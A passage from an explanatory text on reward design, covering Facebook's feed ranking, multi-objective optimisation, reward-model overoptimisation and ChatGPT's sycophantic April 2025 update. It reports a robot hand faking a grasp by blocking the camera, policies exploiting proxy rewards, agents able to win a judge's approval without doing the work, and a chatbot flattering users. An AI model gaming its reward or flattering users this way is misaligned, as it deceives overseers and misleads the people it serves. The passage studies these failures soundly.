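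Chronological order is not an obvious solution either. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists a 2018 presentation in which a Facebook employee reported that use drops immediately wherever the company turns ranking off. The employee also thought ranking had made friendships on the site shallower, because people can add friends freely if they will rarely see those friends' posts.

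### Dominance and the Pareto front

Multi-objective optimisation distinguishes changes that sacrifice one objective for another from changes that do not. One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If activity and misinformation are the only two objectives, the feed of late 2020 dominated the one before it, because people saw less misinformation and were just as active. Choosing it therefore did not require deciding how much activity to give up for a more accurate feed.

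The *Pareto front* is the set of options that no other available option dominates. On the front, any gain on one objective requires a loss on another. For three years, Facebook's staff debated the angry reaction as though the feed were on the front, when a change of weights could apparently have improved it on some objectives without making it worse on others.

Suppose now that a company has three possible feeds and scores each from 0 to 10, first for conversation and then for accuracy:

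- $A = (10, 1)$, a lively feed full of rumours
- $B = (1, 10)$, a reliable feed that nobody discusses
- $C = (5, 5)$, a feed that does moderately well on both

None of these dominates another, so all three are on the front. Many people would choose $C$. Yet no weighted sum ever does. If conversation has a weight of $w$ and accuracy $1-w$, the scores are

$$A: 1 + 9w \qquad B: 10 - 9w \qquad C: 5$$

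The scores of $A$ and $B$ always add up to 11, so the higher score is at least 5.5, which beats $C$ whatever the weight. As $w$ rises past one half, the winner jumps from $B$ to $A$. A team that tuned the weights by trial and error would see only the two extremes and might conclude that no compromise existed.

No weights pick $C$ because, on a graph, it lies below the straight line between $A$ and $B$. Choosing the highest weighted sum is like sliding a ruler inwards from the top right, at an angle set by the weights, until it touches an option. The ruler can touch points where the front bulges outwards, but never one in a hollow. If $C$ were $(6, 6)$, it would lie above the line, and equal weights would pick it.

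### Limits and priorities

The company could reach $C$ by requiring an accuracy of at least 4 and choosing the feed with the most conversation among those that qualify. This rules out $A$, the opposite extreme from $B$, and leaves $C$ ahead of $B$. The designer no longer needs an exchange rate but does need the right threshold. If the threshold is 5.1, $C$ fails and $B$ wins. If it is 11, no feed qualifies, and someone has to decide which requirement to relax.

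A limit also stops a high score on one objective from making up for a severe failure on another. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) criticise weighted rewards for AI models because enough helpfulness can offset a serious breach of safety. Facebook had a similar problem with its penalties, which could halve the score of a post that its systems classified as harmful. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Half a billion was still enough to put a post at the top of the feed. A rule that kept posts classified as harmful out of the top positions would have worked however high they scored.

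The choice of what to protect with a limit matters as much as the level of the limit. Anna Stepanov, who presented the proposals on downstream MSI to Zuckerberg, wrote afterwards that Facebook would not launch the change if it materially reduced MSI. This limit protects the proxy, so the company can reduce misinformation only in ways that barely lower MSI.

A *lexicographic* order ranks the objectives and uses a lower one only to break ties on those above it, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match. With conversation first, $A$ wins, and it would still win if its accuracy were 0 and a rival scored $(9.99, 10)$. The designer has to be sure that no gain on a lower objective could justify any loss on a higher one. Measured quantities rarely tie exactly, so the second objective may never affect the choice. Designers can avoid this by treating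 all options that meet a threshold as tied. If a conversation score of 5 is good enough, $A$ and $C$ tie, and $C$ wins on accuracy.

Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) use a gentler kind of priority in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*. Robots usually train on a sum of rewards for the task, such as running fast, and rewards for style, such as saving energy. Each reward produces its own adjustment to the policy, and these adjustments can conflict. Suppose the task reward would change two settings by $(1, 0)$ and the style reward would change them by $(-1, 1)$. The sum is $(0, 1)$, so the robot makes no progress on the task. Their method removes the part of the style adjustment that opposes the task, leaving $(0, 1)$, and the sum becomes $(1, 1)$.

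Across 13 standard simulated tasks, this improved performance by an average of 4.6% over ordinary training, with larger gains where the rewards conflicted more. The designer has to classify every reward as task or style, but doesn't have to balance the weights as finely.

### Curved utilities, and when to average

A designer who wants balance can also replace the weighted sum with a non-linear utility. For example, multiplying the two scores gives 10 for $A$, 10 for $B$ and 25 for $C$. Another common choice, *Chebyshev scalarisation*, starts from an ideal point, here $(10, 10)$, and picks the option whose worst weighted shortfall is smallest:

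$$\min_{x}\ \max_i\ w_i\,|z_i - f_i(x)|$$

Here $z_i$ is the ideal score on objective $i$ and $f_i(x)$ is the actual score of option $x$. With weights of one half, the worst shortfall is 4.5 for $A$ and $B$ and 2.5 for $C$, so $C$ wins. Besides the weights, the designer has to choose the shape of the curve or the ideal point.

With a non-linear utility, the designer also has to decide whether to average before or after applying it. Suppose the company tosses a coin each day and shows everyone $A$ or $B$. The average scores are $(5.5, 5.5)$, which beat $C$ on both objectives, and their product is 30.25. But on any single day, the product is only 10. In symbols, for a vector of scores $\mathbf{r}$ and a utility $u$, the two calculations are

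$$u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{r}]) = 30.25 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{r})] = 10$$

The first calculation is suitable if only the long-run average matters, as with a company's yearly totals, and under it the coin toss scores higher than $C$. The second is suitable if each result has to be acceptable by itself. For example, a reader who gets only rumours on election day gains little from a reliable feed the day after. Under this calculation, $C$ scores higher than the other two feeds and the coin toss. With a weighted sum, the two calculations always agree.

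This also limits the case against weighted sums. If options can be mixed and only averages matter, nobody needs $C$, and the weighted sum misses nothing of value.

### Computing the front and letting people choose

Designers can postpone the decision by finding the whole Pareto front, or a good sample of it, and letting people pick a solution from it. This avoids setting weights in advance, but it requires computing many solutions and giving someone the authority and information to choose.

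The simplest method is to train a separate policy for each of many sets of weights. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested it on Deep Sea Treasure, a small game in which a submarine looks for treasure. More valuable treasures are further away, and the agent loses a point for each step, so every treasure is a different trade-off between value and time. The front has a hollow like the one at $C$. Shah and Jeewa trained agents with 11 pairs of weights, using both weighted sums and Chebyshev scalarisation, and repeated everything ten times.

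Both kinds of scalarisation favoured some parts of the front, and they often lost good trade-offs they had found during training. Their performance depended heavily on the front's shape, which designers seldom know beforehand. Pareto Q-learning, which learns many trade-offs at once and keeps those that no other trade-off dominates, reached a similar overall score much faster. But it stores values for every combination of state and action, so it needs too much memory for large problems.

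These methods still assume that someone has written a reward for each objective. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead learns the rewards from several teachers who want different things. Each teacher compares pairs of short clips of a robot's behaviour, and the system trains a separate reward model on each teacher's answers. It then trains a set of policies, each giving the teachers different weights, and people choose among them. Keeping the reward models separate helps because merging the teachers' answers into one reward would hide the disagreement that people need to see to make that choice. In simulated tasks such as running and closing a drawer, LEMUR came closer than rival methods to matching an agent trained on the true rewards, on both objectives. But each policy still maximises a weighted sum, so the method cannot find a compromise like $C$.

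Facebook gives users a little control over their feeds, but they cannot see or change the weights in the ranking score. According to Meta, clicking "Show more" or "Show less" temporarily changes the score of a post and others like it, and users can switch to a chronological feed.

### What the score leaves out

All these methods balance only the objectives that someone has listed. MSI gave points for comments and reshares but had no term for accuracy. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies what happens to features that the objective omits.

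Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a world with $L$ features, and people value more of each one. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. The objective covers only some of the features. Whenever an omitted feature is above its lowest possible level, the optimiser can reduce it and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective covers. They prove that an optimiser that reaches the highest possible score therefore pushes every omitted feature to its minimum.

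Suppose a feed has 10 units of space to divide between lively posts, $x$, and reliable ones, $y$. The true value is $\ln x + \ln y$, so each extra unit of either kind adds less than the last. The objective includes only $\ln x$.

| Lively posts | Reliable posts | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

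At first, the proxy and the true value rise together, because the feed has too few lively posts. After the halfway point, the true value starts to fall, and it falls without limit as the last reliable posts disappear. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out when such unlimited loss occurs for any incomplete objective. Roughly, the remaining gains on the listed features must be too small to offset the growing losses on the omitted ones.

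The conclusion depends on the features competing for resources. Removing the weight on angry reactions reduced misinformation without reducing activity, so at that point reducing misinformation did not compete with activity. An omitted feature may improve along with a listed one, as when conversations between close friends are the ones that people find meaningful. The harm is limited if the omitted feature cannot fall below a tolerable level. For instance, Facebook removes posts that break its rules, which stops the feed from getting worse beyond a certain point. The harm is also limited if the optimiser stops early or can make only small changes.

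Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The designer can require the optimiser to leave unchanged any features the objective omits, but only if the optimiser can identify those features and how its actions affect them. Alternatively, people can keep revising the objective as results come in. Facebook's repeated changes to its weights are a slow version of the second remedy. The feed kept ranking posts with a positive weight on the angry reaction for more than a year after the company's own researchers had linked that reaction to misinformation.

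### Whether the last step needs one number

Vamplew and colleagues, who dispute that a single reward is enough for general intelligence, argue that a system should keep its rewards separate as a *vector*, a list with one number for each objective. An agent that has learned about conversation and accuracy separately can adapt quickly if people's priorities change, whereas one trained on a fixed sum may have to start again. The first agent can also use a non-linear utility and report what it sacrificed in a decision. Vamplew and colleagues consider an agent that maximises one fixed number more dangerous, because nothing else in its objective restrains it.

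The obvious reply is that the agent has to do something, and any choice implies a trade-off. Someone who picks $C$ over $A$ has decided that gaining four points of accuracy is worth losing five points of conversation. If the choices are consistent, a single number can represent them, as we would expect from the reward hypothesis.

The reply is right about the final choice but does not justify a weighted sum. The product of the two scores is also a single number, and choosing by it gives $C$. The reply also leaves open who should make the trade-off and when. Facebook could store separate predictions for comments, anger and accuracy and still produce one ranking. It already predicted each reaction separately, which is why it could change the weight on one of them without retraining everything. A vector reward makes such changes easier but does not determine what the new weights should be.

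The reply also assumes that people can always make the comparison. In most systems that learn from human judgements, an expert has to prefer one of two results or call them equal, and designers often discard the cases where the expert can't decide. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, add "incomparable" as a fourth answer and treat it as evidence that objectives conflict.

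Their model estimates how much better one result is than the other on each objective. A preference becomes more likely as the sum of these differences grows, and "incomparable" becomes more likely as they spread apart. If one feed beats another by 9 points on both conversation and accuracy, the differences are $(9, 9)$, and the expert should clearly prefer it. The differences between $A$ and $B$ are $(9, -9)$. Their sum is zero and their spread is large, so the most likely answer is "incomparable".

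The extra answer makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly in such clear cases can have a *convex* training loss, a bowl-shaped error in which every low point is the lowest. Training may therefore settle on a set of rewards that isn't the best fit to the answers. The designer also has to specify the number of objectives, because finding the smallest number that explains a set of comparisons is computationally intractable in general.

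## Summaries trained on human comparisons: learned reward models

Facebook's staff could at least list the actions they wanted to encourage, but for many tasks nobody can write such a list. Most readers can tell which of two summaries is better, but few could turn that judgement into a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about a robot that should scramble an egg. It is not clear how a designer would calculate the reward from the robot's sensor readings.

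Training can take thousands of hours of experience, so it is impractical for people to score everything the robot does. Christiano and colleagues asked people for a small number of judgements and trained a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the rest. Its predictions serve as the reward. Because the reward model is itself a proxy, an optimiser can keep raising its score after the results have started to get worse. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*.

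### From robot clips to Reddit posts

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on Atari games and simulated robots. Three processes ran side by side:

1. The agent acted, and a standard training algorithm adjusted its policy to raise the predicted reward.
2. A program selected pairs of video clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long. A person chose the better clip, called the two equal or declined to compare them.
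3. The reward model trained on all the comparisons so far.

People spent three to five seconds on each comparison and judged less than 1% of what the agent did. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which Christiano and colleagues saw no clear way to write a reward by hand.

The raters could judge only what the clips showed. In one of the project's experiments, a robotic hand learned to appear to grasp a ball by moving between the ball and the camera. More comparisons from the same camera angle would not have corrected this, because the clips looked like successful grasps.

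Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to language models that summarise Reddit posts. They collected almost 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries. People preferred the resulting model's summaries to those written by the people who wrote the posts 61% of the time. Summaries from a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries were preferred 43% of the time. Some of the gain came from the models trained on comparisons writing longer summaries, and at one model size length explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training.

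In an earlier project, raters had favoured summaries that the researchers considered poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their raters and monitored their answers. The raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. However, as Stiennon and colleagues optimised policies harder against the reward model, people preferred the new summaries at first but judged the most heavily optimised ones worse, even though the predicted reward had kept rising.

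### Fitting scores to choices

The reward model reads a post and a summary and returns a number, $r$. The *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952, converts the difference between two such numbers into the probability that a person prefers summary A to summary B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the gap is 1 and the predicted probability that the person chooses A is 73%. Training lowers the *loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. The loss is $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$ if the person chose A and $-\ln 0.27 = 1.31$ if they chose B.

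A surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one. When the gap is 1, a choice of A pushes it up with a strength of 0.27, and a choice of B pushes it down with a strength of 0.73. If 73% of raters choose A, the pushes cancel and the gap stays at 1.

Only differences between scores matter, as with chess ratings, so the zero point is arbitrary. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because otherwise one careless answer about two very different clips could distort the scores.

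### Staying close to the starting policy

A reward model is most reliable on outputs like the ones people compared. Developers therefore usually penalise a policy for moving away from its starting point. They measure the distance by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, between the trained policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

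The sum covers every possible output $y$, and the unit is the *nat*. The KL divergence is 0 when the two policies are identical and grows as the trained policy puts more probability on outputs that were rare at the start.

Stiennon and colleagues trained their policy on the reward model's score minus a penalty:

$$R(y) = r(y) - \lambda \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The penalty, averaged over the policy's outputs, is $\lambda$ times the KL divergence. It keeps the policy near familiar summaries and discourages it from writing the same kind of summary every time. The best policy under this reward multiplies each output's original probability by $e^{r(y)/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

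For example, suppose the starting policy writes summaries A and B equally often, and their scores are 1.2 and 0.2. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the best policy writes A 88% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.33 nats. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it writes A more than 99.9% of the time. A weak penalty therefore lets a small difference in score, which may be an error, determine almost everything the policy writes.

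### A model that stands in for people

Measuring the decline precisely would take many human judgements, because people would have to evaluate every policy at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by using a model in place of the people.

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained earlier on human judgements, and treated its scores as the truth. They called it the *gold* model.
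2. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers.
3. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on these comparisons. These were the proxies.
4. Gao and colleagues optimised a policy against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether its answers had really improved.

They used two optimisers, which were reinforcement learning, in most runs without a KL penalty, and *best-of-n sampling*, which draws $n$ answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n does not change the policy, but the selected answers follow a different distribution from single answers, so that distribution also has a KL divergence from the starting policy.

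To calculate it, rank all possible answers by proxy score and let $u$ be the share of them that a particular answer beats. Selection makes that answer $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. The average logarithm of this ratio among the selected answers is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For best-of-16, this is $2.773 - 0.938 = 1.835$ nats. The figure rises slowly, to 5.9 nats for best-of-1,000 and 10.0 for best-of-60,000.

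### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. The score rose and then fell with both optimisers. They fitted a different curve to each, in which $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets the strength of the decline.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ | $d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$ |
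| Slope | $\alpha - 2\beta d$ | $\alpha - \beta - \beta \ln d$ |
| Distance at the peak | $\alpha / 2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gain at the peak | $\alpha^2 / 4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gain back to zero | At 2 times the peak distance | At 2.72 times the peak distance |

With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, best-of-n peaks at a distance of 2.5, or 6.25 nats, with a gain of 1.25. Reaching the peak takes about 1,400 answers per question. The gain is 0.99 for best-of-16 and 1.16 for best-of-60,000, which is past the peak. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$ give a peak at a distance of 4.5, or 20 nats, with a gain of 1.8.

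Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at zero, so it probably fails very close to the starting policy.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline was weaker. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Using four times as many new comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same ones four times made no difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

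Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence from the initial policy than best-of-n did to reach the same proxy score. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the optimisation pressure of different methods. Two policies can have the same divergence even if one differs from the initial policy in many ways that do not affect the reward and the other in a few ways that raise it sharply.

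The experiment cannot show how far people's judgements would have fallen, because the gold model and the proxies were all versions of GPT-3 and may have shared errors that people would have noticed. It also leaves out the difference between what raters choose and what they want. A gold model trained on the clips of the robotic hand would have scored the false grasp as a success. If people choose answers that flatter them, a reward model that copies their choices perfectly will still reward flattery, a problem that ChatGPT's users later encountered. Gao and colleagues add that their policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, so the curves may not hold for more capable systems.

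### Tests on newer models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4 was the judge, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of the answers did not fix overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

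Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy should move when its reward model has learned from $M$ comparisons. In their mathematical model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A KL budget of $K$ nats allows a policy to pick roughly the best of $e^K$ answers, which limits how much it can gain. The data set another limit, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and contain no information about the rest. If a share $p$ of all answers suits a given question, then

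$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm of the number of comparisons, increasing it further cannot raise this limit and increases the risk of overoptimisation. The budget should therefore grow with that logarithm, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 questions. The peak gain in gold score closely followed the square root of $\ln M$. If it were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the evidence for diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The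 experiment used no human raters, and it selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies using language models as judges of creative writing. A policy writes two stories, the judge picks one, and training makes the policy more likely to write stories like the one chosen. The gold judge, with 32 billion parameters, was trained on readers' votes on Reddit stories and agreed with 79% of the votes in a test set. Smaller judges then learned to predict its choices. Some gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first.

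The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the verdict-only judges did on stories written by people. But in seven of eight matched settings, the verdict-only judges trained policies that reached a higher peak gold rating, and in five of the eight the gap was larger than the estimated sampling error. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of human stories is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will train a policy, whose stories change as it learns from the verdicts.

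On average, the gold rating fell between its peak and the end of training, and it fell about twice as far with reasoning judges. With a reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that policy size barely affected where the peak came.

The ranking of the judges may partly reflect the gold judge's own biases, since the gold judge also gives only verdicts. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a verdict-only judge's best-rated policy had the same opening line. When a different language model compared 80 pairs of stories, it picked the story from the verdict-only side in 42 pairs, which is close to chance.

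### Rare, very large errors

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in gold score to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. Normally distributed noise cannot explain the decline, because it only slows the rise in true value. As an example of the extremal form, if the longer answer was better in every comparison, a reward model may keep giving higher scores for length. The policy then learns to write answers far longer than any the raters saw.

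Developers rely on the KL penalty to keep the policy away from such outputs. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that whether the penalty can do so depends on how common very large errors are. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

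Consider a policy that behaves exactly as it did at the start, except that it produces an output with an error of at least $t$ with probability $10/t$. This adds at least 10 to its average proxy reward, whatever the value of $t$. The KL cost depends on how rare such outputs were before:

| Original probability of an error above $t$ | KL cost, $t = 1{,}000$ | KL cost, $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
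| Heavy tail, $t^{-3}$ | 0.15 nats | 0.0003 nats |
| Light tail, $e^{-t}$ | 9.9 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy can make the same gain with a smaller KL divergence by relying on rarer, larger errors. At $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, it changes only one output in 100,000, so its true value is almost the same as at the start. Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the true value is light-tailed, such a policy may be no better for people than the starting one. Training might not find it, but the KL penalty does not rule it out.

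The KL penalty protects the goal if the reward model's error is light-tailed and independent of the true value. If the true value also has no upper limit, designers can raise the average true value as far as they like by relaxing the penalty.

It is essential that the errors be independent of the true value. Suppose true value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and only mediocre outputs, those with a true value between −1 and 1, have errors. If those errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, nearly all the very highest scores belong to mediocre outputs. As the designers raise the score required to pass, the average true value of the outputs that pass levels off at no more than 1.

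Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. The larger model's scores on text from a language model roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would move 13 nats from its starting point and gain only 0.03 in reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, but the results suggest that these models have light tails. If Gao and colleagues' reward models also had light tails, a likely explanation for the decline is that error and true value were not independent. The features that the proxy overrated may also have made the answers worse.

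Capping the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure but can distort the goal. A trading program with a capped reward, for example, would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Raters who disagree

The Bradley–Terry formula treats disagreement between raters as noise around a single set of scores, but raters often disagree because they want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users have well-off parents and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which is for students from low-income families. Training on these preferences makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which benefits most users slightly but deprives poorer students of information they need to pay for college.

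For example, suppose 80% of users gain 1 point from an answer that leaves out the grant and nothing from one that mentions it, while the other 20% gain 10 points from the mention and nothing without it. Mentioning the grant is worth 2 points on average, and leaving it out is worth 0.8. But comparisons record only which answer each person prefers, not how much it matters to them. Since 80% of comparisons favour leaving the grant out, the reward model scores that answer 1.39 higher.

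Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with more than two options, the fitted scores rank options by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons an option wins against the others. The result assumes unlimited data and the same number of comparisons for every pair. In another invented example, 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

- A wins 60% of comparisons against B and 60% against C, for an average of 60%.
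- B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%.
- C wins 40% against A and none against B, for an average of 20%.

The reward model gives B the highest score, although most raters prefer A to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that this is a known weakness of the Borda count. Without C among the options, A would have won.

Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters all falsely rank B last, B's average falls to 40% and A wins. The developers might then conclude that B is a bad answer, even though every rater's true first or second choice is B.

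As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested it on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The predicted range was wide where the two aims conflicted. Penalising answers with a wide range made the reward model much less likely to favour harmful answers to prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training.

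A range shows that people disagree, but developers still have to decide whose preferences should prevail. Like Vamplew and colleagues, Gans (2026) argues in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* for leaving some of that decision until later, in case people's goals change. In Gans's economic model, training on one fixed weighting of those goals works well if the goals are stable and the reward is accurate, but it can amplify the error if the reward is wrong.

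### Ensembles, penalties and fresh comparisons

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes uncertainty estimates, often from an *ensemble* of several reward models, as a practical way to limit overoptimisation. Three reward models might give one summary scores of 3.0, 2.8 and 0.4, and another 2.0, 1.9 and 2.1. The first has the higher average, 2.07 against 2.0, but a rule that subtracts the spread of the scores from their average, or uses the lowest score, ranks the second higher.

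As in the CoastRunners lagoon, agreement between the estimates does not show that they are right. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Singha's method of discounting uncertain rewards still prevented nearly all safety violations when the simulated ratings contained up to 30% random noise, but such noise is easier to detect than a bias shared by all the raters.

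The evidence for the KL penalty is weaker than its wide use suggests. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a policy at a given KL divergence had the same gold score with or without the penalty. The penalty only limited how far the policy moved, as ending training early would have. In Raychev and colleagues' tests with a verdict-only judge, the weakest of five penalties gave the highest gold rating, which peaked at 1,122 compared with 357 for the strongest. A strict penalty can therefore prevent most of the available improvement, at least when the gold judge and the proxy have similar biases.

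Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes deals with the problem more directly, because people then judge the outputs that the current policy produces. Christiano and colleagues found that this kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same:

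$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\ln d + \beta\ln k)$$

At a distance of 4.5 in the reinforcement learning example above, using two stages instead of one would raise the gain from 1.8 to 3.0. Gao and colleagues did not test this formula, and it cannot hold for a very large number of stages. New comparisons also do not correct the raters' own errors. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other in ways that preserve their shared blind spots.

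### Written rubrics

Instead of learning a score from comparisons, developers can give a language model a *rubric*, a written list of requirements, and ask it to check each output against them. People can read and correct the rubric. However, if an account of a task is fluent, the model may wrongly mark the task as complete.

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, tried to reduce this error by basing the rubric on records of AI agents' work with known outcomes. A language model repeatedly revised the rubric, and a program kept the versions whose verdicts agreed best with those outcomes.

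On customer-service tasks, the final rubric passed 11.5% of failed attempts, while a judge with general, hand-written criteria passed 17.3%. The difference was only three attempts, and the rubric's overall agreement with the true outcomes was not significantly better. On shopping tasks, the rubric ranked results more accurately, but the general judge's scores were slightly closer to the true scores.

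Quinn and colleagues used the rubric to evaluate finished work, not to train an agent. An agent trained on the judge's verdicts would have many chances to find wording that the judge accepts even when the agent hasn't done the work. If a program can check whether the agent made a booking, developers can use that check as the reward instead of asking a judge to infer the outcome from the agent's account.

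## ChatGPT's flattery and its goblins: learned rewards in a released product

Developers train a commercial chatbot on several rewards at once, and they have to judge the combined result before millions of people use it. OpenAI has published accounts of two cases in which rewards changed ChatGPT in ways the company did not intend. In the first, an April 2025 update made the chatbot flatter its users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In the second, later that year, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins.

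### How OpenAI trains and tests an update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual training process. A model that has already learned to predict text goes through *supervised fine-tuning*, in which it learns to imitate good answers written by people or existing models. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for qualities such as being correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. The weights on these rewards shape the model's behaviour, much as the weights in Facebook's score shaped its feed.

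Staff then run automatic tests of skills and personality, and safety tests that mostly concern malicious users. Experts also talk to the model at length, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI gives the model to a small number of users in an A/B test and records their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how much they use it.

### The update that flattered its users

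The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The automatic tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the new version. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Four of them said the winning version, which staff called HH, also made people more likely to come back every day. Bing had adopted a similar measure because poor search results drive people away, but people can also return to a chatbot because it flatters them.

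Some of the expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, so it had to weigh good quantitative results against a few people's impressions. It gave more weight to the quantitative results and released the model.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the update to all users |
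| 27 April | After complaints, staff change the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation |
| 28 April | OpenAI begins restoring an earlier version, which takes about a day |
| 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed explanation |

When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

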